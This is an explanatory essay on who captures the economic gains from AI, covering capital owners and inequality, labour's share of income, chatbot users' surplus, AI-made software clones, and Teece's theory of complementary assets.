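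The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is about 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to around 0.75.

But people don't hold the same mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots or running data centres. Company shares should do much better, and the richest 1 percent of US households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorest half own 1 percent. Startups built around AI might gain the most, but ordinary savers can rarely buy shares in private companies. Taking this into account, Trammell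 and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient for income of perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

That figure assumes that everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same return. If the rich continue to save at a higher rate and earn higher returns, inequality keeps rising until nearly everything belongs to the people who were richest when automation arrived, or to whichever of their heirs saved most and invested for the long run.

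If work earns almost nothing compared with capital, poor countries and young people would both lose their usual way of catching up. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines and methods that made their workers more productive. Young people start with little and save from their pay. A country's relative income would instead depend on how much capital it started with, and a person's on what their parents leave them.

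If full automation happens and today's owners keep their property, it follows fairly directly that owning capital will matter more. The second assumption may be the weaker one. A reader of the essay argued that rapid change would create new kinds of capital, that AI systems would know more about them than people did, and that people's share of ownership could shrink to almost nothing. Today's rich would then lose out along with everyone else.

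### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that governments would need to tax capital at rates that rise steeply with wealth. Taxing spending could also equalise consumption, but a few people would still own the robots and factories and hold the power that comes with owning them.

They accept that such a tax would slow growth in a fully automated economy, where machines build more machines and any income that people spend instead of reinvesting reduces the growth rate. In today's economy, a lower rate of saving does not permanently slow growth, because new labour-saving technology drives it in the long run. To limit the slowdown, they would tax large inheritances more heavily and subsidise small ones, possibly by giving every child a sum at birth. Taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing money people plan to spend, because people tend to care less about money they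 will leave behind, and about half of what they leave is left over only because they died sooner than they had planned for.

The bigger problem is that owners can invest elsewhere. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can leave the existing machines where they are but put all new investment in the other country. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. At 100 percent, this would take no more than a year. The need for skilled workers also ties a lot of capital to particular places today, but automated factories would not need those workers.

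Countries would therefore have to agree on the tax. Keeping to an agreement would be harder than it is now. A tax haven with few people can't grow very large today, but an automated one could attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel's main hope is that AI might help governments monitor each other and keep their promises. Land and minerals can't move abroad, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of income worldwide, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

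They also suggest measures that don't directly redistribute wealth. Governments could let small savers pool their money to earn the returns that large investors get, encourage fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public, or require the very rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as US law already requires of charitable foundations.

Laine doubts that governments would redistribute much, and relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large fall in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, provided democracy lasts. They argue that governments would no longer have to let people keep large fortunes to encourage hard work, and that voters tend to think inherited wealth less deserved than earned wealth. Neither argument can be tested yet, because no democracy has had an economy that didn't need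 most citizens' work.

### Goods that people want from other people

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, technology analyst Ben Thompson replies to Trammell and Patel that customers care what they get and sometimes want a person to provide it. The production function misses this because it treats everything people buy as a single product. Listeners like a podcast partly because a particular person is talking, mistakes included, and Thompson expects human art to become more valuable as AI art becomes common. He also points out that the share of the US population working in agriculture fell from 81 percent in 1810 to about 1 percent two hundred years later, and that the people machines displaced found kinds of work nobody had imagined.

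The farming example is weaker than it looks because people who left farms moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. Under full automation, the only such jobs would be those in which customers insist on a human, so the reply depends on how much customers would pay to have a person do the work.

Trammell examined this question in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

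u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods the person consumes, L is the quantity of human-made goods and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1, so this person has a mild liking for human work. The price of each good settles in proportion to the satisfaction that one more unit of it would provide.

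In this example, labour (L) stays at 1 because the number of people is limited, while capital (K) grows. Human-made goods take 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. Machine-made goods become so plentiful that nobody will pay much for one more, and almost all income goes to performers, cooks and others whose human touch people want. Labour's share of income can therefore rise towards 100 percent even though machines can do every job.

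Trammell still thinks labour's share will eventually fall towards zero. One reason is that the owners of other scarce things, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented inventions, would compete with workers for the same spending. Countries might also keep buying weapons as long as their rivals did, however many they already had.

Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. A concert takes up an evening as well as money, so if machines offered a much better way to spend the evening, some people would turn down the concert even if it were free. Similarly, few people would go back to travelling by horse if rides were free.

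Trammell's other main reason is that people keep inventing things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend all their extra income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and telephones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of US soft-drink sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, although nobody else could legally make it and the company could keep it as scarce as it liked. Rivals introduced drinks that were different but good enough.

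The US economy offers some support for this view. The Forethought essay cites a 2023 study by the economist Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer people spend more of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to make, and that capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both should have raised labour's share of income, but it fell because people found new uses for capital fast enough to outweigh both effects.

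Trammell accepts that people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, and that human-made goods will at least slow the fall in labour's share of income. Hairdressing and nursing have long resisted automation, but until machines can do them well, nobody can tell how much of that is because customers want a person. Demand for human work might also benefit only a few people. If most of the money went to famous musicians and athletes, labour's share could stay fairly high while the typical worker's share collapsed.

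### Whether today's owners would stay ahead

A reader of Laine's essay offered another reply, that "capital" is too broad a category to be useful. Once AI can do the work, value should move to whatever production runs short of next, such as chip factories, electricity or rare minerals. Owners of those things would gain at the expense of other owners, and the existing elite would split. Laine answered that chip factories and power stations are also capital. That is enough to defend the claim that income moves from workers to owners, but it gives less support to the claim that society becomes static, since a shortage in an unexpected place could make new people richer than the existing elite. Shortages can have the same effect within a single market, where a maker may depend on whoever owns the one thing AI can't supply.

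In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt Laine's prediction. Some are deliberately strange, such as people moving into simulated worlds where everyone can be rich. Alexander takes taxation most seriously and calls it "pretty likely". Voters may reject wealth taxes while they think investors drive growth, but they may feel differently about immortal billionaires who do no work. A tax that pushed the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate would gradually even out fortunes. A government that tries this alone would face a serious difficulty, because capital could leave the country, as Trammell and Patel point out.

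Alexander also points out that small savings could grow quickly. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year and everyone received a basic income of $50,000, a person who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later. Someone who started with $1 billion would have $1 trillion, and so would still be richer. But people alive at the start would be far richer than anyone born later, and the gap between generations could matter more than the gap between today's rich and poor.

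In his Stratechery article, Thompson asks why ownership should matter if machines can meet every material need, and he attributes much of the worry to envy, because people judge their lives by comparing them to others'. This is a fair response to someone who fears that most people will be poor, but Trammell and Patel do not predict that. It also doesn't answer Laine's concern about power, since a comfortable person may still have no say in how the country is run. Thompson's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that it would be odd for AI to become capable enough to do everything while people kept control of it and property law stayed as it was in 2025.

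### Labour's share so far

If the theory is right, labour's share of income should start to fall as AI takes over more work. But a fall is hard to attribute to AI, because labour's share of US national income has dropped markedly since the 1980s, a decline that began long before generative AI (Axios, *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*, 2026).

Makridis and Johnston tried to isolate AI's effect using records covering over 95 percent of US employers from 2017 to 2024. They estimated each industry's exposure in each state, meaning how much of its work AI could affect, from the occupations it employed before the pandemic. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher (a measure of typical distance from the average), output was about 10 percent higher by 2024, employment 3.9 percent higher and the total wage bill 4.8 percent higher.

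Wages made up roughly 60 percent of output, so if output starts at $100, wages start at $60. Output then grows by $10, and wages grow by 4.8 percent, or $2.88. Workers therefore receive about 29 cents of each added dollar, when they would have needed 60 cents to keep their share. Their share falls from 60 percent to 57.2 percent (62.88 ÷ 110). Makridis and Johnston describe the fall as five percentage points, but their figures imply a fall of 2.8 points, which is about 5 percent of the original share.

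The 29-cent figure also depends on which version of the research one uses. The working paper, *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026), puts the rise in output at 7 percent. If the wage bill still rose by 4.8 percent, workers would receive 41 cents of each added dollar. That is still less than 60 cents, so workers' share of total output would still fall, but by less than half as much.

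A bigger difficulty is that the effects begin in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to earlier business tools, including GitHub Copilot for programmers and Jasper for marketing copy. These may have had some effect, but many other things also changed in 2021, the year after the pandemic began. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in how easily people can do them from home and in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic. Makridis and Johnston's working paper controls for shocks that hit a whole state or a whole industry in a given year, such as a nationwide software boom. Those controls would not remove any advantage that firms with many office workers had over other firms in the same industry because their staff could work remotely.

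One part of the results matches the theory well. Employment rose by about 4 percent where AI probably needs a person to work with it, but did not change measurably where AI could do the task alone, and total wages there fell slightly. If AI improves and can do more tasks alone, workers' share should fall further. Makridis and Johnston leave open whether the profits will last or competition will eventually remove them.

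In European regions, labour's share of income tended to fall where inventors filed more AI patents, though the data cover an older kind of AI. *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* (Minniti, Prettner and colleagues, 2026) covers 238 regions in 21 countries from 2000 to 2017 and reports that a doubling of AI patenting goes with a drop of 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points in labour's share. The journal article it summarises, *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025), uses 273 regions and gives the same range in percent rather than percentage points. Labour's average share was 52 percent, so a fall of 1.6 percent is only about 0.8 percentage points. The article estimates that AI lowered labour's share by between 0.09 and 0.31 percentage points over the whole period.

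Workers with medium or high levels of education lost the most, mainly through lower pay rather than lost jobs. This fits the idea that AI competes with office work more than earlier machines did. But the effect is tiny, patents record where companies invent AI rather than where they use it, and the data do not specifically cover generative AI. The study is therefore weak evidence about how ChatGPT and its successors affect wages.

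Both the American and the European figures also exclude the profit of one-person businesses from labour's income. Minniti and colleagues define labour's share as employees' pay divided by the region's total output, and the American wage bill consists of what companies pay their workers. A self-employed founder's profit is therefore counted as capital's, even if the founder owns only a laptop. If people left jobs to work for themselves with AI, labour's measured share could fall while those people earned more than before.

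Studies of individual firms find milder effects. Using data on more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* finds that adopting AI raised output per worker at European firms by 4 percent and did not reduce employment in the short run. The gain came from "capital deepening", meaning that each worker had more capital to use. At these firms, AI seems to have made capital and labour more productive together, as it would if σ were still low.

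Economists have long found the question hard. In the nineteenth century, David Ricardo became more pessimistic about what machines would do to workers. The Nobel-winning economist Paul Krugman became less pessimistic in 2026, writing that he was more sceptical of some extreme scenarios than he had been less than four months earlier.

### While AI still needs founders

People who hold this view mostly accept that AI is helping founders now, and Laine wrote that it had made entrepreneurship easier. The reader who objected to the word "capital" gave the example of lawsuits, where a rich party can create so much paperwork that a poorer one runs out of money. One person who is good at using AI may now be able to keep up with that paperwork. Laine agreed that this was an important benefit.

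During this period a founder and an AI system are complements. Better AI makes a founder with a good idea more productive, but the founder still has to choose the idea, find customers and decide what to do when something goes wrong. Laine thinks founders could do well for a long time if AI remained a tool that needed someone to direct it, but considers that fairly unlikely. Once AI no longer needs that direction, an investor has no reason to share the profits with a founder. The evidence on new firms is consistent with AI not having reached that point, since Bena and colleagues found no clear effect on firm entry for the uses of AI that needed least human guidance.

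New companies also affect inequality, because they are one of the main ways new fortunes overtake old ones. Trammell and Patel note that founders and early employees own much of a young company while it grows fastest, which keeps some of the gains from going to people who were already rich. They expect this to stop when the entrepreneurs themselves are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Until then, they advise anyone who wants a large share of future wealth to start saving early, join or found a private AI company and take big risks, although they warn that most people who try this will go bust.

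## The view that most of the gain goes to users

If AI lets one founder build a product in a month, it lets others build much the same product. People who think users will get most of the gain expect these rivals to undercut each other until they earn little more than their costs.

### How new rivals lower the price

Suppose 1,000 people want the app that a buyer would pay up to $100 for, and building it costs $15,000 without AI. Each copy costs $12 to supply and the maker charges $30, so the maker earns $18 per copy, or $18,000 in all. After paying for the building work, the maker has $3,000 left.

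A second maker with an equally good app would have to charge less to attract customers. If the price fell to $20 and the two makers shared the buyers equally, each would earn $4,000, less than the $15,000 it costs to build the app. So the second maker stays out, and the first can keep charging $30.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of building the app to $1,000, while a copy still costs $12 to supply. The second maker enters the market, and then a third.

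| Makers | Price | Each buyer keeps | Each maker earns from sales | Each maker has left after building the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $70 | $18,000 | $17,000 |
| 2 | $20 | $80 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $15 | $85 | $1,000 | $0 |

A fourth maker would lose money, so only three enter. The price is still $3 above the cost of a copy, and that $3 pays for building the three apps. If building an app cost almost nothing, more makers would enter and the price would move closer to $12. These prices are only an illustration. Two makers of identical apps might cut their prices to $12, while makers whose apps differed could stop sooner.

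Between the first row and the last, buyers gain $15,000 in total and the first maker loses $17,000. The $2,000 difference is the cost of building the same app two more times. Entry by rivals can do more good than this if the lower price attracts new buyers or if the rivals build something better.

Competition can also push prices too low for makers to recover their development costs. Makers often can't see how many others are working on the same idea. Once an app exists, the money spent on building it is gone, so its maker has a reason to keep selling at any price above $12. If six makers entered at once and the price fell to $13, buyers would benefit greatly, but every maker would lose money.

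### What innovators kept in the past

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tried to measure how much of the gain from new technology has stayed with innovators, using data on US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. "Schumpeterian profits", named after Joseph Schumpeter, are profits a firm earns by keeping some of the return from its innovations.

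Nordhaus worked out how profits should change when productivity rises, both if firms keep the savings and if they pass them on to customers. He then used US data to estimate how much of the savings firms had kept.

Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total gain from their innovations. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, restates this as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit it gets from innovation. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, and judged that this share then shrank by about 20 percent a year. If an invention saved $100 a year, the innovator would keep $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth. Customers would keep benefiting long after that, so the innovator's share of the total gain is much lower than 7 percent.

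*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), a revised version, added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny share of the gain. The alchemist in the title would get rich from turning lead into gold only until other people learned how and gold became cheap.

Nordhaus offers excessive optimism as one explanation for why people innovate for so little. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, suggests that investors in the technology bubble of the late 1990s may have made a similar mistake by overestimating how much of the gain internet companies could keep. Makers who overestimate their future profits are also more likely to crowd into the same market, as the six app makers did.

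The 2.2 percent figure is rough. Some of the growth in productivity came from public research and better education, so commercial innovators created only part of the gain and may have kept more than 2.2 percent of that part. The estimate also counts only profits, leaving out the salaries that firms paid to inventors. And it ends in 2001, before app stores and social networks became large businesses.

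Even if the figure is right, some innovators can still become very rich. If an innovation creates $1 trillion of value, a 2.2 percent share is $22 billion. The figure is also an average across a few people who made fortunes and many who lost money.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

The most direct estimate of what users gain from generative AI comes from two surveys of US adults who use it, 1,491 in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a randomly assigned sum, one of seven from $1 to $500. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) had explored this method for measuring the benefits of digital goods, many of which are free.

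As the offer rises, fewer people refuse it. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers, which can be written as S(p), the share of users who would refuse p dollars. The median valuation is the offer that half of them would refuse. The mean is the area under the curve, up to the largest offer:

mean = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ S(p) dp

The area gives the mean because someone who wants at least $80 refuses every offer below $80, and so adds $80 to the total that the researchers average.

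Between the two surveys, the mean rose from $98 to $124.50 a month and the median from $3.40 to $11.40. (The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in places.) To get a national total, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used another survey's estimate that 56 percent of US adults used generative AI, which gave them 115.33 million users aged 18 to 64:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 months = $172.3 billion a year

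The same calculation for 2025, with 98.78 million users, gives $116.2 billion. A later update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. Individual valuations fell slightly after March, so the latest increase came from new users.

The mean is about eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI far more than the rest do. Half would give up every chatbot for a month for $11.40 or less, or about $137 a year. The mean is $124.50 a month, or $1,494 a year. In March 2026, 12 percent of respondents refused even $500 for the month. If each of them is counted at $500, they account for $60 of the monthly mean, or nearly half, and some would presumably have required much more.

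The people who gain most from AI are mainly those who use it most. Regular users' median valuation was $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users, and people who used AI for work valued it $9.10 more than those who didn't. A college degree made no measurable difference and income made little, so the gains don't go especially to people who are already well off.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users capture most of the gain, because suppliers' revenue is much smaller than users' surplus. They put the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at $14.2 billion in 2025, about a twelfth of the surplus in the United States alone. Collis compared $97 billion of surplus in 2024 with about $7 billion of US revenue and concluded that about 93 percent of the gain went to consumers.

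The comparison has some weaknesses. The $14.2 billion is a forecast that the research firm Gartner made in July 2025, and it leaves out what businesses pay. Revenue is also not the same as value captured. If a supplier loses money on its free users, its investors are paying for part of those users' surplus, and they may eventually stop.

The valuations could be too high, because nobody had to give up their chatbot and people usually want more money to part with something than they would pay to get it. But the researchers counted no valuation above $500, which could make the estimates too low.

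A bigger problem for the view is that the survey measures what people gain from using AI tools, not what customers gain when somebody else uses those tools to make a product. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work. A freelancer who earns a living with a chatbot would want a lot of money to give it up, and the survey would count that amount as consumer surplus, although much of it is income the freelancer earns as a maker. The $172 billion therefore partly supports the view that AI helps people with little capital earn money.

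The survey does support the idea that competition limits what each supplier can charge. It asked people about giving up all AI tools at once, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave similar valuations. People who used several tools did not value them measurably more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the average user may find the tools easy to substitute for one another. If so, the tools are worth a lot together, but each supplier adds little value, like an app maker whose rivals sell something just as good.

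### How long a head start lasts

A maker can charge more than cost until somebody offers a good enough copy. In 2026, copies of some products appeared very quickly.

A game developer called Nas posted a video of an early version of a game about finding one needle in a stack of 5 million pieces of hay. According to zukalous (2026), in *AI Cloners Are Here. Are Indie Devs Cooked?*, the video went viral, and within a week Nas had a page for the game on Steam, an online shop for PC games. Other developers made pages for their own versions. One released a demo, and another released a full game before Nas could, so Nas had no head start in selling the idea. Parker (2026), in *Devs Of Needle In A Haystack Clone Angry It's Been Cloned*, reported that the developers of one copy then accused another of being a byte-for-byte copy of theirs.

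Short videos used to be one of the few cheap ways to get a new game noticed. Klepek (2026), in *Fighting in the Clone Wars With Sloppy Forgeries*, reports that developers now fear a stranger could use a viral clip to build their game before they do. zukalous, who writes about game marketing, thinks this will happen to very few developers, because a game is at risk only if its idea has already gone extremely viral, its art style is easy to reproduce and its genre is familiar. The makers of a viral fishing game told Rowe (2026), in *Indie devs behind viral fishing game*, that AI-made clones had helped to promote it.

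Large commercial programs are harder to copy. In October 2026, the developer Brandon Thomas released free imitations of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop and Premiere, built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. TechSpot's *Software is over* reports that Thomas promised they would fully match the originals within a month. Less than a week after that article, Harper (2026) reported in *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office* that he was moving on to office software. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, called the recent clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products "mostly-functional". A researcher who studies open-source software told Koebler that engineers were saying the subscription software business model was dying.

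Thomas was soon more cautious, saying the programs were "not anywhere close to ready", according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026). According to the project's plan, they were 45 percent ready for real work and needed another 2,300 to 4,100 hours of work by AI agents. Ten agents working day and night could finish in 10 to 17 days, if the estimate was right and nobody had to stop to check the results. Popular AI (2026), in *ArtCraft review*, tested the programs and judged that most professionals could not yet switch to them, although the drawing program could already handle ordinary jobs. If the programs fail on professionals' files, they put little pressure on Adobe's prices.

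AI copies fastest when a computer can check the result. Hobbyists have long decompiled old video games, which means rebuilding their source code from the finished programs. The administrator of decomp.dev, a website for this work, wrote that a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years. In October 2026, the site announced that it was closing because AI had broken the hobby's community.

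TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains why AI agents are so good at decompiling games. In the strictest version, the new code must produce a program identical to the original, byte for byte. An agent can write code, run the comparison and try again for hours without a person checking its work. Volunteers had also already spent five or six years working on many of the games that AI finished in 2026.

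Even with an automatic check, copying a large product can take a lot of computing. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes rebuilding a shooting game over three months using more than 500 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies it as a Call of Duty game from 2009 and reports that 83 percent of its functions matched the original exactly. At just ten cents per million tokens, 500 billion tokens would cost $50,000.

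A simple product with a popular idea may therefore have a head start of days, or none, while a program as large as Photoshop still had at least some months in October 2026. These are conspicuous cases, and most products probably never become popular enough for anyone to copy. But a successful product shows imitators what customers want and gives them something to test their copies against.

How much a small maker earns depends heavily on the length of the head start. Troy Johnston's credit card app earns about $3,000 a month. If a rival took two years to copy it and then removed all the profit, Johnston would have earned about $72,000. A two-month head start would have brought in only about $6,000, which might not justify the time spent building the app.

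### Better off without being wealthier

Users could get most of the gain without becoming wealthier. The average chatbot user's surplus of $1,494 a year is a real benefit, but it is not money, and the user can't save it, sell it or borrow against it. A whole population could have better software, more entertainment and good advice at any hour without owning more than before.

A price cut does save money for people who were already paying. When the app's price falls from $30 to $15, someone who would have bought it anyway has $15 left to save. The $70 of surplus they had before was not money they could save. Adobe and Microsoft Office subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars a year, so a designer who could safely cancel $600 a year of subscriptions and saved all of that money would have $6,000 more after ten years, before interest. Lower prices also let people buy more with the wealth they already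 have.

Easier copying can make the owners of existing products poorer. A software company's share price depends on the profits investors expect, so it can fall as soon as they expect cheap rivals. TechSpot notes that IBM's share price fell steeply earlier in 2026 after a single blog post about COBOL, an old programming language. Measured wealth includes the owners' loss but leaves out most of the users' gain, so a country's measured wealth could fall while most of its people became better off.

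The gain is also spread thinly, while the loss can fall on a few people. In the example of the three app makers, each of the 1,000 buyers gains $15 and one maker loses $17,000. This helps someone with a steady wage who buys a lot of software much more than it helps someone with no savings who hoped to build wealth by selling an app.

### When one input stays scarce

Competition can push prices close to costs, but some of those costs may be another company's profit. Suppose every version of the app needs live data from the same company, which charges makers $40 per copy. A copy now costs its maker $52 instead of $12. The price can't stay below $52 no matter how many makers enter, so a buyer keeps at most $48. Competition between the makers helps the data company, because the smaller the margin they need, the more it can charge them. Firms in the fuel supply chain were in a similar position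 between 2000 and 2010, when they took about half of the US airlines' gain.

For game makers, the scarce input is often players' attention. Klepek writes that it has never been harder to get a game noticed, and AI adds games without giving players more time to play them. Thomas's Adobe clones are free, so users keep all the value they get from them. But Thomas also sells access to AI image and video models, and he expects that business to help pay for the free programs.

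## The view that the gain goes to owners of what AI users still need

AI makes products easy to build and copy. People who hold the fourth view therefore expect the profit in many markets to go to whoever owns something that makers still need and can't get from AI, such as a trusted brand, a sales channel or a licence. For example, when every app maker has to buy live data from the same company, competition between the makers helps the data company far more than it helps app buyers.

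### Teece's theory

Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, tried to explain why companies that invent something often earn less from it than the companies that copy it. He argued that who profits depends on how hard the invention is to copy and on who owns the complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to sell it at a profit.

*Appropriability* is how well an innovator can keep the profits from an innovation, given the nature of the technology and its legal protection. Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the article, calls it "tight" when a technology is fairly easy to protect and "loose" when it is almost impossible to protect. For example, appropriability is tight for the Coca-Cola syrup recipe and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that anyone can use after reading about it. Teece thought tight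 appropriability was the exception. Patents often protect less than people expect because rivals can design around them, and secrecy works only if a firm can sell the product without revealing how to make it.

Even tight appropriability only stops copies. It did not protect Coca-Cola from rivals that sold different drinks.

Complementary assets differ in how closely they are tied to the innovation. Generic assets have many uses, like a factory that can make most kinds of running shoe. An asset is specialised if it depends on the innovation or the innovation depends on it, and cospecialised if each depends on the other. The repair shops equipped to service Mazda's rotary engine were cospecialised, because the engine needed them and their equipment was of little use without it.

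An innovator can rent generic assets from whoever offers the best terms. Specialised ones are harder to get because someone has to spend money that they will lose if the product fails. Firms that already own them can therefore ask for a large share of the profit. Combined with the effect of competition on prices, this gives four cases:

| | Many firms can supply what the innovator needs | A few firms control what the innovator needs |
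|---|---|---|
| Copying is hard | The innovator profits, often by licensing | The innovator bargains with the owners, or has time to build the assets |
| Copying is easy | Prices fall and customers gain | The owners of the assets profit |

EMI, a British electronics and music company, is Teece's main example of the bottom right. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing for the complicated machine, and EMI could not provide enough of either. General Electric and Technicare could provide both, and they could also copy the scanner's main features. EMI had lost its lead by 1978 and soon left the business. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover. Missing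 assets may not fully explain EMI's failure, because new US rules on hospital purchases had also shrunk the market.

Royal Crown sold the first canned cola and the first diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business. Heart pacemakers were easy to copy, so the firms with the best access to specialised marketing won.

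IBM's personal computer, by contrast, used ordinary technology when it came out in 1981, but IBM had a trusted name, which got the machine into shops and led other companies to write software for it. By mid-1983, at least 3,000 hardware and software products were available for it.

These cases illustrate the theory better than they test it, because Teece chose them knowing how they had ended. A proper test would also count the innovators who lacked these assets and did well anyway.

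The theory implies that makers with little money are at a disadvantage. Large firms often own the necessary assets already, while a small firm has to build them, buy them or find a partner, and the partner may copy the product. When Apple wanted Canon's help in developing a laser printer, it had to commit to buying a certain number of Canon's printing engines. Most people working alone could not make that commitment, but they can sell their whole business to a company that has the assets they lack, as Maor Shlomo did when he sold Base44 to Wix.

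### How much each party can claim

Teece's theory explains who is in a strong position, and Brandenburger and Stuart's "added value" limit measures how strong that position is. If a maker demanded more than the amount by which total value would fall without it, the others would do better on their own.

Suppose the maker of the app that creates $88 of value for one buyer can reach that buyer only through a platform. For simplicity, the platform costs nothing to run.

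| Makers and platforms | Most each maker can claim | Most each platform can claim |
|---|---|---|
| One maker, one platform | $88 | $88 |
| Two identical makers, one platform | $0 | $88 |
| One maker, two identical platforms | $88 | $0 |
| Two identical makers, two identical platforms | $0 | $0 |

In the second row, either maker could leave and the buyer would still get the app, so neither maker adds anything. If the platform left, there would be no sale and the whole $88 would disappear. In the third row, the platforms are replaceable and the maker is not. In the fourth, both the makers and the platforms are replaceable, and the buyer gets all $88.

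These amounts are upper limits and don't determine how the parties split the total. The buyer can also get up to $88 in each row. If the app sells for $30 in the second row, the platform pays one maker $12 to cover costs and keeps $18, while the buyer keeps $70. A maker's $0 is the amount left after costs. Because costs include pay for the maker's time, the maker who gets the sale earns a wage but no profit.

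A maker whose app is slightly better than a rival's can claim up to the difference in value, even if there is only one platform.

### Skills that AI makes common

Before AI, perhaps only one person in a market could build the app (the first row of the table). AI lets a second person build it (the second row). The first maker's skill is as useful as before, but it no longer gives them bargaining power, because the platform can get the same work from someone else.

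*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that many businesses built on AI have loose appropriability, because general-purpose models can do a passable job of sorting, summarising, drafting and simple reasoning. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies the same idea to firms that sell AI for a particular industry. These firms most need to own cospecialised assets when customers could get nearly the same result from an ordinary request to a leading model. A firm with private training data or hard-won knowledge of its field may be able to profit without owning all of those assets.

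Cheaper AI can also raise the value of the things people use with it. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) predicts that routine writing and customer-service work will lose value, while good data, customer relationships and the ability to supervise AI will become more important.

The consultancy BCG similarly expects expertise and existing collections of data to protect established companies less than before, while trusted relationships, large networks, physical assets and data that a product generates continuously protect them more. Visa, for example, handles more than 257 billion transactions a year, and each one helps improve its fraud detection. These predictions are BCG's judgements rather than measurements.

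BCG doesn't expect existing companies to win everywhere. In retail, it thinks competition will pass almost all of AI's benefit to consumers within a few years. In financial services, regulation and the small number of competitors have let shareholders keep most of the benefit. New companies can also take over the most profitable complement without owning the rest. For example, the US financial company Chime has the customer relationship, while its partner banks hold the deposits.

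### Teece's theory applied to AI models

*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) was an early full application of the theory to generative AI. It focused mainly on which companies would control the models themselves.

Azoulay and colleagues found that patents do little to stop imitation. Google researchers had published the basic design of modern language models in 2017, and much of the science is in textbooks. But companies can keep their training data and finished models secret, and some of the skill of training them is hard to write down. Azoulay and colleagues therefore judged that companies could protect their innovations from imitation fairly well for the moment, though they expected knowledge to spread as engineers changed jobs.

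A leak showed how fragile this secrecy was. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to its Llama model, someone posted the whole model online. Outsiders produced improved versions within a month. By the end of the year, 30 percent of new language models from startups and academic groups were based on Llama or on models derived directly from it.

Azoulay and colleagues nevertheless predicted that a few large companies would dominate because they controlled six complementary assets:

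- the computing needed to train models
- the systems needed to run them for customers
- safety procedures
- tests of performance
- training data that isn't public
- feedback from users that helps to improve the model

The leak gave outsiders a model but none of these, and it did not stop people from adopting products such as ChatGPT. Newcomers would mostly build applications on other companies' models, as app developers build on Apple's and Google's phones.

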